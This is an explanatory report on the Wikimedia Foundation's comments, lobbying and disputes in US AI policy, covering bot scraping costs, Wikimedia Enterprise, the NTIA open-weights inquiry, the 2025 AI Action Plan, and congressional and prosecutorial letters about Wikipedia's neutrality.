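# The Wikimedia Foundation's comments in US AI policy proceedings

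## Why US AI policy matters to Wikipedia's host

The Wikimedia Foundation is the San Francisco nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia and its sister projects, including the media library Wikimedia Commons. Since 2024 it has given its views on artificial intelligence to federal agencies, Congress and a court. Companies that build AI models copy Wikipedia's text and images in bulk, and their products now answer many questions that people used to look up on Wikipedia. The Foundation and most of the largest AI companies are American, so federal rules affect both.

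### Volunteers and the Foundation

Volunteers write Wikipedia, check each other's work, argue over sources, and elect arbitration committees to handle disputes. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), a feature on the Foundation and its critics, reports nearly 250,000 unpaid editors making 324 edits a minute. The Foundation gives them servers and money and stays out of decisions about content. Wikipedia is therefore a community-governed platform, meaning a website whose users, not its owner, write the content and make and enforce most of the rules about it. A law that orders "the platform" to review or label content usually presumes that paid staff will do the work, but on Wikipedia it is done mostly by hobbyists using pseudonyms.

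The Foundation dates from 2003, two years after Wikipedia. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to June 2025 shows revenue of $205.4 million, including $187.6 million from contributions and grants. It had 394 employees. It spent $85.8 million on technology and $60.4 million on what it calls support for volunteers, a category that includes grants, user safety, legal work and advocacy.

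The Wikimedia Foundation's Global Advocacy team handles its policy advocacy. *Meet the Wikimedia Foundation Global Advocacy Team* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2024) lists the policies the team works for, including modern copyright rules, strong privacy rights and "intermediary protections", which shield a website and its volunteer moderators from lawsuits over what users post. The main US protection of this kind is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Stan Adams, the lead specialist for North America, had earlier been general counsel to a US senator and deputy general counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. Rebecca MacKinnon ran the Foundation's policy advocacy from 2021 to 2025, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Rebecca MacKinnon* profile. Jan Gerlach, the director of public policy, signed the team's newsletter in April 2026.

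### The licence, and two ways of using the text

Wikipedia's text carries a Creative Commons licence called CC BY-SA. Anyone may copy, change or sell the text without asking or paying, as long as they give credit (the "BY") and release any adaptation under the same terms (the "SA", for "share alike"). In April 2025, for example, *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reprinted an article from the Foundation's blog. It named the three authors, gave the original source and stated the licence, which made the reprint lawful. A commercial magazine could have done the same and charged for the issue. If it had published a translation, it would have had to let others reuse the translation on the same terms.

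The licence has no exception for AI companies, and the Foundation could not easily add one because the volunteers keep the copyright in what they write. The licence's conditions apply only where copyright law would otherwise forbid the copying, and American law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use. If training a model on an article is fair use, the developer does not need the licence and does not have to give the credit it requires. Courts are still deciding this question in several cases, including one involving OpenAI in which the Foundation filed a brief in October 2026.

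AI developers use Wikipedia in two ways. The first is training. A developer collects a very large body of text, has the model predict it piece by piece, and after each error adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Wikipedia's articles affect the weights, but the finished model ordinarily holds no record of which article contributed what, so it is hard to credit a source for a particular answer. The second is retrieval, which happens when somebody asks a question. Software searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the model's input alongside the question, and the model generates its answer from that input. Because the system has the article's address, it can easily include a link.

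Training and retrieval also load Wikipedia's servers differently. Training requires one very large copy, updated occasionally, while retrieval can require a new request for every question a user asks. In both cases, the user may never visit Wikipedia.

### What the traffic figures measure

Three numbers recur in the Foundation's case. Two come from *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), which *The Signpost* reprinted. The article reported that the bandwidth used for downloading multimedia files had grown by 50% since January 2024, and attributed the growth largely to programs that scrape openly licensed images from Commons in bulk to feed AI models. The figure covers only pictures, video and other media, so it doesn't measure demand for Wikipedia's text. Later slides by Petrillo and Müller, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, omitted this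 qualifier and gave the same 50% as a rise in "bandwidth usage" generally.

In practice, bots harm the Foundation by leaving less spare capacity for surges in human traffic. When former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page drew more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, a few of the Foundation's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Bots did not cause the surge, but Mueller and colleagues argued that bots had used up capacity that would otherwise have absorbed it.

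The second figure is that bots generate at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, meaning requests that reach a core data centre and so use more resources. The Foundation keeps copies of recently requested pages in caching centres around the world, close to readers. These centres can answer requests for popular articles, but requests for obscure ones travel on to the core. People cluster on the same few topics while crawlers work through everything, so bots account for only about 35% of page views but most of the requests that reach the core. Staff noticed this while moving systems, when they saw that only a fraction of those requests ran JavaScript as a normal browser would. The 65% covers bots of every kind, not just the AI industry's, and has no dollar cost attached to it.

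Some of the Foundation's own community thought it was partly to blame for the problem. In the discussion under the reprint, a *Signpost* team member who writes as HaeB pointed out that developers who want Wikipedia's text can download it as a "dump", a single bulk file that puts less load on the servers than scraping. No public dump of Commons media had existed for over a decade, so developers who wanted those files did not have that alternative. HaeB also worried about the "right to fork", the freedom to copy a whole project and restart it elsewhere, which volunteers value as a check on the Foundation. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that is available in dumps, probably because companies prefer one tool that works on every website. This is a good answer about text but a weaker one about images, which are what the 50% figure measures.

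The third number is a drop of roughly 8% in human page views, which the Foundation reported in October 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. It compares some months of 2025 with the same months of 2024, not the full years. The figure also depends on telling people from bots, which is getting harder. Pew puts nonhuman views at more than 88 billion in 2025. A Wikimedian writing in The Signpost (2026) noted that filters always miss some bots, and guessed that the true human audience was smaller than the charts showed.

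The reason readers left is less certain than the Wikimedia Foundation suggests. Its draft annual plan for 2026–27 (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026) described a "structural shift" as people get their information from AI summaries and chatbots. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) offers some direct evidence, reporting on a University of Washington paper which found that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the metric. The draft plan also states that nearly 90% of visitors have historically come through Google search. If both figures are right, Wikipedia lost four or five visits in every hundred this way, which would explain much of an 8% fall but not all of it. The *Signpost* writer was sceptical that AI summaries were the main cause, citing outside data that showed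 monthly visits down 23% between 2022 and 2025, and suspected a generational change.

The Foundation needs readers because its donors and editors come from among them. The draft plan estimates 1.5 billion monthly readers, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. At those ratios, losing a million readers would mean about 5,000 fewer donors and 180 fewer editors. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because people who are satisfied with an AI summary are likely to be those who wanted a single fact and were never going to edit.

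### Wikimedia Enterprise

The Foundation also sells data feeds to the companies that strain its servers. It announced this paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, in 2021 for organisations that reuse its content on a large scale. One feed returns the latest version of a requested article, another supplies a whole language edition as a file updated hourly, and a third streams changes as editors make them. The hourly file suits training, and the other two suit retrieval, where an outdated article can lead to a wrong answer. Customers pay for speed, volume and guaranteed service, since the licence already lets them use the text.

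On 15 January 2026, Wikipedia's 25th birthday, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers for the first time. Google and several smaller firms were already on the list. The parties did not disclose the financial terms.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise financial report fiscal year 2024-2025* lists revenue of $8.3 million for the year to June 2025, up 148% from $3.4 million, and expenses of $4.4 million. Wikimedia Enterprise had 13 commercial customers at the end of that year, including some on trial and some that paid in kind.

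The Foundation has a financial interest in some of the rules it argues about. Anything that makes unpaid scraping harder or legally riskier gives heavy users a reason to subscribe, and the Foundation would lose customers under a rule that kept AI developers away from openly licensed text. Its policy staff also discuss Enterprise in their policy work. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Don't Blink* (2026), a monthly advocacy bulletin, records that Adams presented the Enterprise model on 26 March 2026 at an event on scraping and the open web, hosted by Georgetown University's law school and his former employer, the Center for Democracy & Technology. The April newsletter recommended Enterprise to its policy readers as a way for technology companies to help sustain Wikipedia.

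Enterprise brought in $8.3 million in 2024–25, or 4% of the Foundation's revenue, and the Foundation formalised a policy in May 2025 that caps this share at 30%. Donations still pay for nearly everything. The Foundation's commercial interest seems unlikely to drive its views on copyright or open models, but that interest is growing quickly and bears most directly on what the Foundation says about scraping.

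### Ways of addressing the federal government

An outside organisation can write to an agency, lobby Congress or file a brief in somebody else's lawsuit.

Agencies invite written comments through public notices, and anyone may respond. When an agency proposes a binding regulation, it generally has to consider the significant comments it receives and explain its response, and a court can strike down the rule if it does not. When an agency issues a request for information, it is gathering opinions, perhaps before it has decided to do anything, and can ignore all of them. The Foundation's 2024 comment on open AI models and its March 2025 response on the White House AI Action Plan both answered requests of this second kind. Such comments can put arguments on the public record and give officials facts or wording, but they cannot compel a reply, and an agency cannot rewrite a statute however persuasive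 a comment is.

The Foundation lobbies Congress because only Congress can change copyright law or Section 230. Such changes need a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature, so most lobbying is about getting a hearing, amending a draft or stopping a bill. Under the tax rules that the Foundation has chosen to follow, a charity of its size may spend up to $1 million a year on lobbying without paying a penalty tax, and no more than a quarter of that on appeals to the public. The Foundation reported spending $174,297 on lobbying in its 2024–25 return, including $96,230 on direct approaches to legislators. These rules count only attempts to influence legislation and generally exclude comments on an agency's plans and briefs to a court, so the lobbying figure understates what the Foundation spends on influencing policy.

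The last route is an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Federal trial judges have wide discretion to accept or reject one, and appeals courts generally require the parties' consent or the court's permission. An amicus cannot add claims, call witnesses or appeal the result, and the judge need not mention the brief in the decision. But an amicus can explain consequences that the parties have no reason to raise, such as how a ruling would affect a nonprofit encyclopedia when a publisher and an AI company are fighting over money. If an appeals court accepts the argument, it can shape a precedent that binds the courts below. A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties, though other judges may find it persuasive.

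## The comments to federal agencies in 2024 and 2025

### The 2024 inquiry into open-weight models

In early 2024 the Foundation commented on whether the government should restrict open-weight models, AI models whose weights anyone can download and run. It was responding to an inquiry by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. President Biden had ordered the inquiry in October 2023. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in three countries, the comment period ran from 20 February to 27 March 2024.

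Biden's order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as designing biological weapons or finding targets for cyberattacks. In its request, NTIA asked about the risks and benefits of publishing such models' weights and about what policy should follow. Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, said in the Department of Commerce announcement that open weights put powerful tools within reach of more people, but "that same accessibility also poses serious risks".

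A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and takes requests over the internet, so it can refuse some requests, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It loses those powers once it publishes the weights, because anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies. A regulator who worries mainly about misuse therefore has a reason to prefer closed models, even though everyone else would then depend on a few companies' prices and terms.

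The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, summarized the Foundation's position in *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The Foundation wanted regulators to support beneficial uses of open technology instead of depending on more closed systems to reduce risk. It also believed that open models and the infrastructure needed to deploy them could be "an equalizing force for many jurisdictions around the world" because they could offset historical disadvantages in people's ability to find, learn from and use knowledge.

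The mention of infrastructure matters because open weights would remove only one obstacle. A university in a poor country could download a model for free and adapt it to a local language without an American company's permission, but it would still need computers, electricity and skilled staff, which are expensive. The argument also covers only benefits. If publishing a particular model would help someone build a weapon, equal access would not remove that danger, and a regulator would still have to weigh it against the benefits.

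Researchers at Stanford and Princeton recommended to NTIA that the government do that by looking at marginal risk, which is the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other technology. Releasing a model adds little risk if it repeats dangerous instructions that a search engine already returns, but much more if it can correct a novice's mistakes in the laboratory and nothing else available can.

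The Foundation was one of many commenters. NTIA (2024) reported more than 300 comments in April, and the Open Source Initiative later counted 362. Meta, Microsoft, the venture capital firm a16z and the US Chamber of Commerce all supported open models, mostly on grounds of innovation and competition. Google's point about users in emerging markets came closest to the Foundation's argument about unequal access. Other commenters were more cautious. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, wanted safeguards on every foundation model, open or closed, in proportion to its risk, and the Future Society wanted the government to set risk categories and thresholds. The Open Source Initiative campaigns for openness and selected the comments it found compelling, so its list probably makes opinion look more favourable to open models than it was.

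NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, found that the evidence available at the time did not justify restricting open weights. It did not rule out later restrictions, and recommended that the government gather and evaluate evidence on the risks and be ready to act. The Foundation had argued for supporting open models on principle, so it could welcome this result, although it was provisional.

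NTIA adopted marginal risk as its test and states on its report page that the findings were "based in large part on this feedback", meaning the comments and two public events. *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024), from the Open Technology Institute, a think-tank programme that had also commented, praised the breadth of the analysis. None of this singles out the Foundation, since dozens of commenters had urged the same result, some with far more money and staff in Washington.

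### The request for an AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed his own, which called for an AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a request for information on 6 February and accepted responses until 15 March. According to NITRD, the federal coordination office that helped run the process, the Plan was to set out actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. The White House wanted to know how the United States could stay ahead, whereas NTIA had asked commenters to weigh risks against benefits. An argument like the one the Foundation made in 2024, about disadvantaged countries' access to knowledge, would need some reframing to answer the White House's question.

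Searches found neither the text nor a description of a Foundation response to the White House, and did not confirm that the Foundation filed one. Any requests it made about open knowledge, human-created content, transparency or community-governed platforms are therefore unknown here. The official table of responses lists respondents by name, so readers can use it to check whether the Foundation filed.

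In April the White House (2025) published all 10,068 responses. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations and sort them by topic. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes 9,313 responses to individuals. About 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, and many dealt with the effect on artists. More than 90% were hostile in tone, very short and without much substance.

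That left 755 responses. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the same figure for filings by companies, nonprofits, governments and other bodies. IFP judged 721 of the 755 likely to contain substantive ideas. Across the whole set it found 4,784 recommendations, of which 1,129 touched on infrastructure such as power stations and data centres and 156 on open-source AI. Data and intellectual property were together one of the three most popular topics. Anything the Foundation sent on these subjects would have been one of many submissions, particularly if it was about copyright.

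### Reading, licensing and the meaning of open

Garcia (2025), writing for Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that works on technology policy, listed four priorities, the first of which was to protect the rights to read and learn that make AI training possible. The idea rests on an old distinction in copyright law, which protects the way an author expresses facts but not the facts themselves. Wikipedia's editors rely on that distinction when they restate the facts from a newspaper article in their own words and cite it. If training is a kind of reading, a developer should not need permission for it any more than an editor does.

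The comparison between training a model and editing an article is weaker in some places because a developer has to copy whole articles, whereas an editor only has to read them. A model can also sometimes reproduce long passages, and it can serve millions of people who might otherwise have visited the source. But if developers had to get permission, Google or OpenAI could afford to negotiate with hundreds of publishers, while a university group that plans to give its model away probably couldn't. Anyone who wants both strong licensing rules and plenty of open models has to explain who would pay for the licences.

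Publishers see the same copying as taking something they sell. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body, wrote its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) on behalf of more than 2,200 American publishers, from the largest newspapers and magazines to very local ones. Its members want AI developers to respect their rights in what they publish and to license it. A newspaper that has already paid its reporters has much less to sell to developers if they may train on its archive without asking.

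Neither position fully suits Wikipedia. If AI developers could train on it without permission, its volunteers would lose the credit that CC BY-SA requires. Requiring permission would let volunteers insist on credit but would bring them no money, since the licence is free. The Foundation gave its view of fair use in its October 2026 court brief.

A separate dispute concerned the word "open". The Open Source Initiative (OSI) responded jointly with the Apereo Foundation, which supports open source software in universities. OSI's *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* noted that the request listed open source development among its topics. OSI also reported that IFP's database lists the joint response as a call for the government to encourage open source AI and establish a common definition of it.

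The Initiative had published such a definition in October 2024. It requires a developer to release the model's weights and code, along with enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. Many models loosely called open source, including Meta's Llama models, don't meet the definition. The choice of definition would have practical effects if, for example, an agency gave preference to open source AI when buying software. The clause on data is the most relevant to Wikipedia because a developer who followed it would have to disclose any training on Wikipedia.

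The AI Alliance (2025), a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that IBM and Meta launched, thought it "premature to adopt a formal definition" of "open". It used the word for any model whose weights are public under a licence that permits research and commercial use, so a developer could call a model open without disclosing anything about the data. The Alliance wanted federal agencies to stop preferring proprietary models, the administration to keep export controls off open models, and Congress to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics access to computing power and data.

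### What the Plan did with these requests

The administration released the Plan on 23 July 2025, with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, NTIA is to bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The section also recommends giving academics and startups wider access to computing power, software and data through the Research Resource. The Plan lets developers decide whether to release their models' weights and commits the government to creating a supportive environment for those who release them.

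On open models, the Plan is closer to the Foundation's 2024 comment than NTIA's report was. NTIA declined to recommend restrictions for the time being, while the Trump administration backed open models outright, though for different reasons from the Foundation's. The Foundation had hoped that open models would reduce old inequalities between countries. The Plan treats them as a strategic asset, arguing that they could become global standards and that the United States should therefore lead with models built on American values. Someone in a poorer country might get the same free download under either rationale, but the two could easily lead to different policies, for example on whether the US government should pay for computers abroad.

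The Plan encourages open-source AI but does not adopt the Open Source Initiative's definition of it. It groups open-source and open-weight models together as models that anyone may freely download and modify, and does not mention disclosing the training data in that passage. This is much closer to the AI Alliance's usage.

No single comment can be credited with the result. The administration had another strong reason to care about open models, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a very capable one in January 2025, two weeks before the request went out. The AI Alliance cited articles on the Chinese challenge in its own response. In Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, Nicholas Garcia thought it clear that some of the expert commenters' messages had reached the White House, and pointed to the Plan's support for evaluating AI systems and for research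 on how they work internally. Garcia may be right, but the inference rests on similarities between the Plan and the comments, and officials could have held those views before anyone commented.

The Plan contains no recommendation on copyright. According to Publishers Weekly (2025), the Association of American Publishers at first responded positively to parts of it. Then, at a summit in Washington the same day, President Trump said that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article or book that a model learned from. He compared training to a person reading and gaining knowledge, but acknowledged that copying or plagiarising an article was a different matter. His comparison closely resembles the analogy behind Public Knowledge's first priority, and his position was nearly the opposite of what publishers wanted.

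The speech changed no law, and in the same week Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted work or personal data without consent. But the speech suggests that the number of comments mattered little. According to IFP's figures, more than 8,800 individuals had written in about AI and copyright, most of them unhappily, yet the Plan did not address the subject and the president sided with the developers. Public Knowledge was also dissatisfied. Garcia listed access to training data, computing power and research talent among the real constraints on AI innovation, and called the Plan's solutions in those areas "severely lacking".

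On transparency, the Plan recommends that federally funded researchers disclose the non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their research. The recommendation does not cover commercial developers in general, so it would not help a Wikipedia editor find out whether a company had trained its chatbot on a particular article. The Plan does not address credit for the people whose writing the models learn from, or the upkeep of the sites that publish it. It also offers no protection for community-governed platforms. Their main legal protection is Section 230, which only Congress could strengthen.

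Even where the Plan was favourable, it consisted mostly of recommendations that agencies still had to carry out. Trump also signed three executive orders on 23 July, which do bind federal agencies, as IAPP points out. They dealt with "woke AI" in the federal government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI technology. None covered copyright, credit for sources or volunteer-run websites.

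## Scrutiny from Washington and lobbying, 2025 to 2026

While the White House was drafting the Action Plan, other officials began to question how Wikipedia is run. Between April and October 2025 the Foundation received letters from a federal prosecutor, a bipartisan group of House members, the House Oversight Committee and the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. The officials complained mainly of propaganda and political bias, as Wikipedia's critics have for years. Their newer worry was that AI models learn from the site, so a slanted article could mislead people who never open it.

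### The prosecutor's letter

On 24 April 2025 Ed Martin, the acting US attorney for the District of Columbia, wrote to the Foundation to question its tax exemption. Under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, a charity keeps this exemption only if it operates for educational or similar purposes. Martin alleged that the Foundation was letting foreign actors manipulate articles and spread propaganda to Americans, which he considered incompatible with an educational mission. He also objected that most of its board members were foreign nationals. *Wikipedia Got a Letter from the Government the Other Day*, a passage-by-passage commentary on the blog The Wikipedian, pointed out that Martin gave no example of the propaganda.

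Martin wrote that AI companies train their models on Wikipedia and that, if foreigners had manipulated the data, this could "launder information on behalf of foreign actors". The worry is plausible in principle, because a chatbot may repeat a dubious claim from Wikipedia without the footnote and editing history that a reader of the article could check. The Free Press, which first reported the letter, cited a person close to Martin who said Martin was looking into how edits from certain countries might influence ChatGPT.

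Martin asked the Foundation to answer twelve questions and provide documents going back to January 2021, all by 15 May. In one question, Martin requested the Foundation's contracts and correspondence with AI companies and search engines. Another concerned what the Foundation does about search results and training data when editors delete harmful content that other companies have already copied. The Foundation can do very little, because it cannot recall text that a developer has downloaded, and editing an article does not change a model already trained on it. A retrieval system picks up the correction once it fetches the new version. The question was reasonable, but as The Wikipedian argued, it should have gone to the AI companies.

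The letter had a weak legal basis. The Internal Revenue Service normally handles tax exemptions, and The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2025) quoted *Nonprofit Quarterly* on a federal law that bars senior executive officials, including the president, from asking the agency to investigate a particular taxpayer. Martin's letter was a request rather than a subpoena, so the Foundation did not have to answer. He also described the Foundation as incorporated in the District of Columbia, but it is a Florida corporation, according to *Timeline of Wikipedia–U.S. government conflicts*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki. The threat was still serious because the Foundation depends on donations, and American donors could no longer deduct their gifts if it lost its exemption.

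The Foundation responded with a press statement, which the Jewish Journal attributes to Jacob Rogers, the Foundation's associate general counsel. The statement described Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sources and the nearly 260,000 volunteers who oversee content, but did not address AI. In it, the Foundation offered to explain how the site works "in the appropriate forum". On 3 May, Wikimedia Czech Republic's *Wikimedia Receives Request for Cooperation from the U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) reported that the Foundation's lawyers and leaders were preparing a reply. Jeanine Pirro succeeded Martin, and Beutler Ink's newsletter *Wikipedia Under Fire* described it as unclear whether she would continue the inquiry.

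### Two letters from the House

The next letter, dated 30 April, was bipartisan. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, signed it with Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, and 21 other House members (Office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, 2025). They relied on a report by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism. The ADL had identified about 30 editors who together made more than 1.5 million edits in a decade, and alleged that they had coordinated to slant articles against Israel and in favour of Hamas.

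The members had some support from within Wikipedia. The English-language edition's 15-member Arbitration Committee had recently barred eight people from editing articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including five on the ADL's list. The bans don't establish that all 30 editors on the list were working together, however, and the total of 1.5 million edits doesn't show how many were biased. According to the Wikipedia timeline, some scholars questioned the ADL's methods, though Wikipedia's editors are hardly neutral in this dispute.

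The members described Wikipedia as a key source for large language models, which use its content in their answers. They asked whether the Foundation had investigated if prolific editors were secretly acting for Iran or Hamas, when it verified editors' identities, and whether it was considering AI tools to enforce its rules. Stephen LaPorte, the Foundation's general counsel, replied on 15 May.

The House Oversight Committee (2025) sent the third letter on 27 August. James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, and Nancy Mace, who chaired its technology subcommittee, cited LaPorte's reply in a footnote as an acknowledgement that the Foundation had acted on misconduct by editors. They were investigating whether foreign operations and people at taxpayer-subsidised universities were using Wikipedia to influence American opinion. They cited the ADL report again, along with an investigation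 by the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, into pro-Kremlin efforts to manipulate Wikipedia and news outlets that AI developers use for training. The Atlantic Council investigation gave them a stronger basis for concern than Martin had, because it concerned an identifiable campaign and a way for edited pages to influence chatbots. Comer and Mace conceded that virtually every online platform has to deal with bad actors.

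They set a deadline of 10 September for six sets of records dating from January 2023. These included the Foundation's analyses of possible state-backed editing and the Arbitration Committee's records of disputes over editors' conduct. The most contentious demand was for the names, IP addresses and activity logs of every editor the Arbitration Committee had disciplined for any reason, including disputes unrelated to Israel or Russia. An IP address can point to a person's home or employer.

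Editors had particular reason to fear being identified that year. In January, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, leaked documents from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had described a plan to unmask Wikipedia editors it accused of antisemitism by using facial recognition, hacked databases and decoy websites that record visitors' IP addresses. The head of the project promised to share its findings with policymakers. No evidence connects the plan to the committee's request, but an editor could easily worry that both would lead to editors being identified.

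Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argued that under the First Amendment Congress has no authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. This probably goes too far, because courts give Congress wide latitude to investigate subjects on which it could pass laws, including foreign influence operations. The objection is much stronger against the demand for editors' identities, since the committee could study how Wikipedia handles manipulation without learning who the editors are.

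The Foundation confirmed that it had received the letter and told reporters it would review and respond to it. By 28 August it had not published a formal response. Its standing policy is to disclose private user data only when a request is legally valid, and it keeps relatively little such data.

### Senator Cruz and the argument over neutrality

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the broadest case against Wikipedia in a letter in early October 2025, which his committee published in *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*. He wrote that every major large language model had been trained on Wikipedia, which therefore "shapes what Americans read today and what technology will produce tomorrow". The training claim is very likely true of the leading models, but outsiders cannot confirm it for every major model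 because developers rarely publish full lists of their training data.

Much of Cruz's argument concerned a list on which Wikipedia's editors record their consensus about how reliable news outlets and other sources are. They rate CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable, but Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science. Editors are supposed to base articles on reliable sources, so if the list wrongly excludes conservative outlets, even an editor who follows every rule will write articles that lean left. Cruz also cited a Manhattan Institute study that found more negative sentiment attached to right-leaning political terms than to left-leaning ones in Wikipedia articles. He objected as well to Foundation grants to groups such as Art+Feminism.

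The sentiment study is consistent with Cruz's explanation but does not prove it, because differences in the events or sources that articles describe could also explain the differences in tone. Defenders of the list would answer that it rates accuracy, not politics, and that anyone can read the discussions behind each entry. Editors also had a reason beyond politics for blacklisting the Heritage Foundation's website, a decision Cruz criticised, because they did so after the plan to unmask them leaked. This evidence does not settle whether editors judge conservative and liberal outlets by the same standard, since that would require comparing the outlets' errors.

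According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cruz Says Wikipedia Has ‘Left-Wing Bias’*, Cruz gave the Foundation until 17 October to send documents on how people create, edit and supervise articles, a list of arbitration cases about bias since 2020, and any revisions of the neutrality policy. The Foundation confirmed that it had received the letter. In an interview for Ars Technica's *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*, Rogers said he thought much of the letter rested on misunderstandings, including about who sets editorial policy, which is the volunteers' job. He added that the Foundation was happy to help people understand how Wikipedia works, despite the pressure such letters bring.

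Rogers was right about the division of labour, but critics can fairly ask whom a reader should hold responsible if the Foundation cannot correct a biased article and the volunteers are mostly anonymous. The Foundation holds that the volunteers' own procedures provide accountability. The eight bans show that these procedures sometimes work, although the ADL alleges that the slanted editing had gone on for ten years. Officials also raised opposing concerns. Martin criticised the Foundation's "hands-off policy" on editors' misconduct, while Cruz, noting that it was now acting against the alleged campaign on Israel, asked how far it was intervening in editorial decisions.

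Some criticism came from people with no stake in American party politics. In *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025), a researcher who had served on the Foundation's advisory board objected to its new draft guidelines for studies of Wikipedia's neutrality. The researcher thought the Foundation was telling academics what to study and how to interpret the results, and might discourage independent work. This criticism is awkward for the Foundation because its main defence is that it leaves questions of neutrality to others.

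In September 2025 Elon Musk announced Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that his company xAI would generate with AI as an alternative to Wikipedia. He promised that it would be free of Wikipedia's biases. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had suggested the project and its name at a conference that month.

### Hiring lobbyists

The Foundation also began to spend much more on lobbying. Lobbying firms must report their clients, fees and subjects to Congress every quarter. The law firm Holland & Knight reported $150,000 in fees from the Foundation for the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a political news and data service that summarises these filings. The firm assigned nine lobbyists, including three former members of Congress. One of them, Tom Davis, had chaired the House committee that was now investigating Wikipedia. The Foundation hired another law firm, Steptoe, in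 2025.

Legis1 lists another $150,000 for the fourth quarter, with seven lobbyists, including Christopher Armstrong, a former chief counsel on the House and Senate committees that write tax law. That experience is useful to a charity whose tax exemption is under threat. For the second quarter of 2026, the latest listed, Legis1 again reports $150,000, with four lobbyists. The fee for the second half of 2025 was $300,000, compared with the $174,297 that the Foundation reported for all its lobbying in the year to June 2025. The two figures follow different rules about what counts as lobbying, but that probably doesn't explain such a large increase. A full year at this rate would cost $600,000, which is below the $1 million that the tax rules allow.

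The 2025 filings describe the work as "issues related to Wikipedia's governance and policies" and "advocacy related to artificial intelligence". They name no bill, so they don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Legis1 links the hiring to pressure from Republicans, including Cruz. Cruz wrote his letter after the third quarter had ended, so it cannot explain the start of the contract. Martin's letter and the House letters are more plausible explanations, though the Foundation may simply have wanted more help as Congress took up AI. A decade earlier, in the second quarter of 2015, its lobbying firm at the time, Thompson Coburn (2015), reported no activity on its behalf.

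### What the Foundation told policymakers about scraping

In public, the Foundation's staff talked to Washington mainly about the costs of scraping. According to the Foundation, Stan Adams spoke at the State of the Net conference in February 2026 about what increased scraping was costing it. He also raised its worry about losing touch with readers when other products reuse its content.

Adams shared the session with Lila Bailey of the Internet Archive, the nonprofit library that preserves copies of web pages. Bailey asked for remedies that would not damage the open web. The Archive uses its own crawlers to collect pages, so a website that blocks all bots to keep AI companies out also disappears from the historical record. A law against scraping could have the same effect if it made no exception for archives. The Foundation took up this concern at the Georgetown event on 26 March, where Adams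 asked for ways to protect free sites from the financial and technical strain of scraping and singled out the Archive as a service that needed protecting. His audience included AI developers, scraping companies and policy researchers.

Drawing on its own experience, the Foundation offered paid access through Wikimedia Enterprise as the remedy. At an event alongside State of the Net, Lane Becker, who runs its commercial partnerships, described it as a unique opportunity for companies that rely on the projects. In March the Foundation more cautiously called it one potential way for free sites to survive. The caution is sensible, because few free sites have a product that Google or Amazon would pay for. The Archive would find it especially difficult to sell access, since other people own the copyright in most of the pages it preserves.

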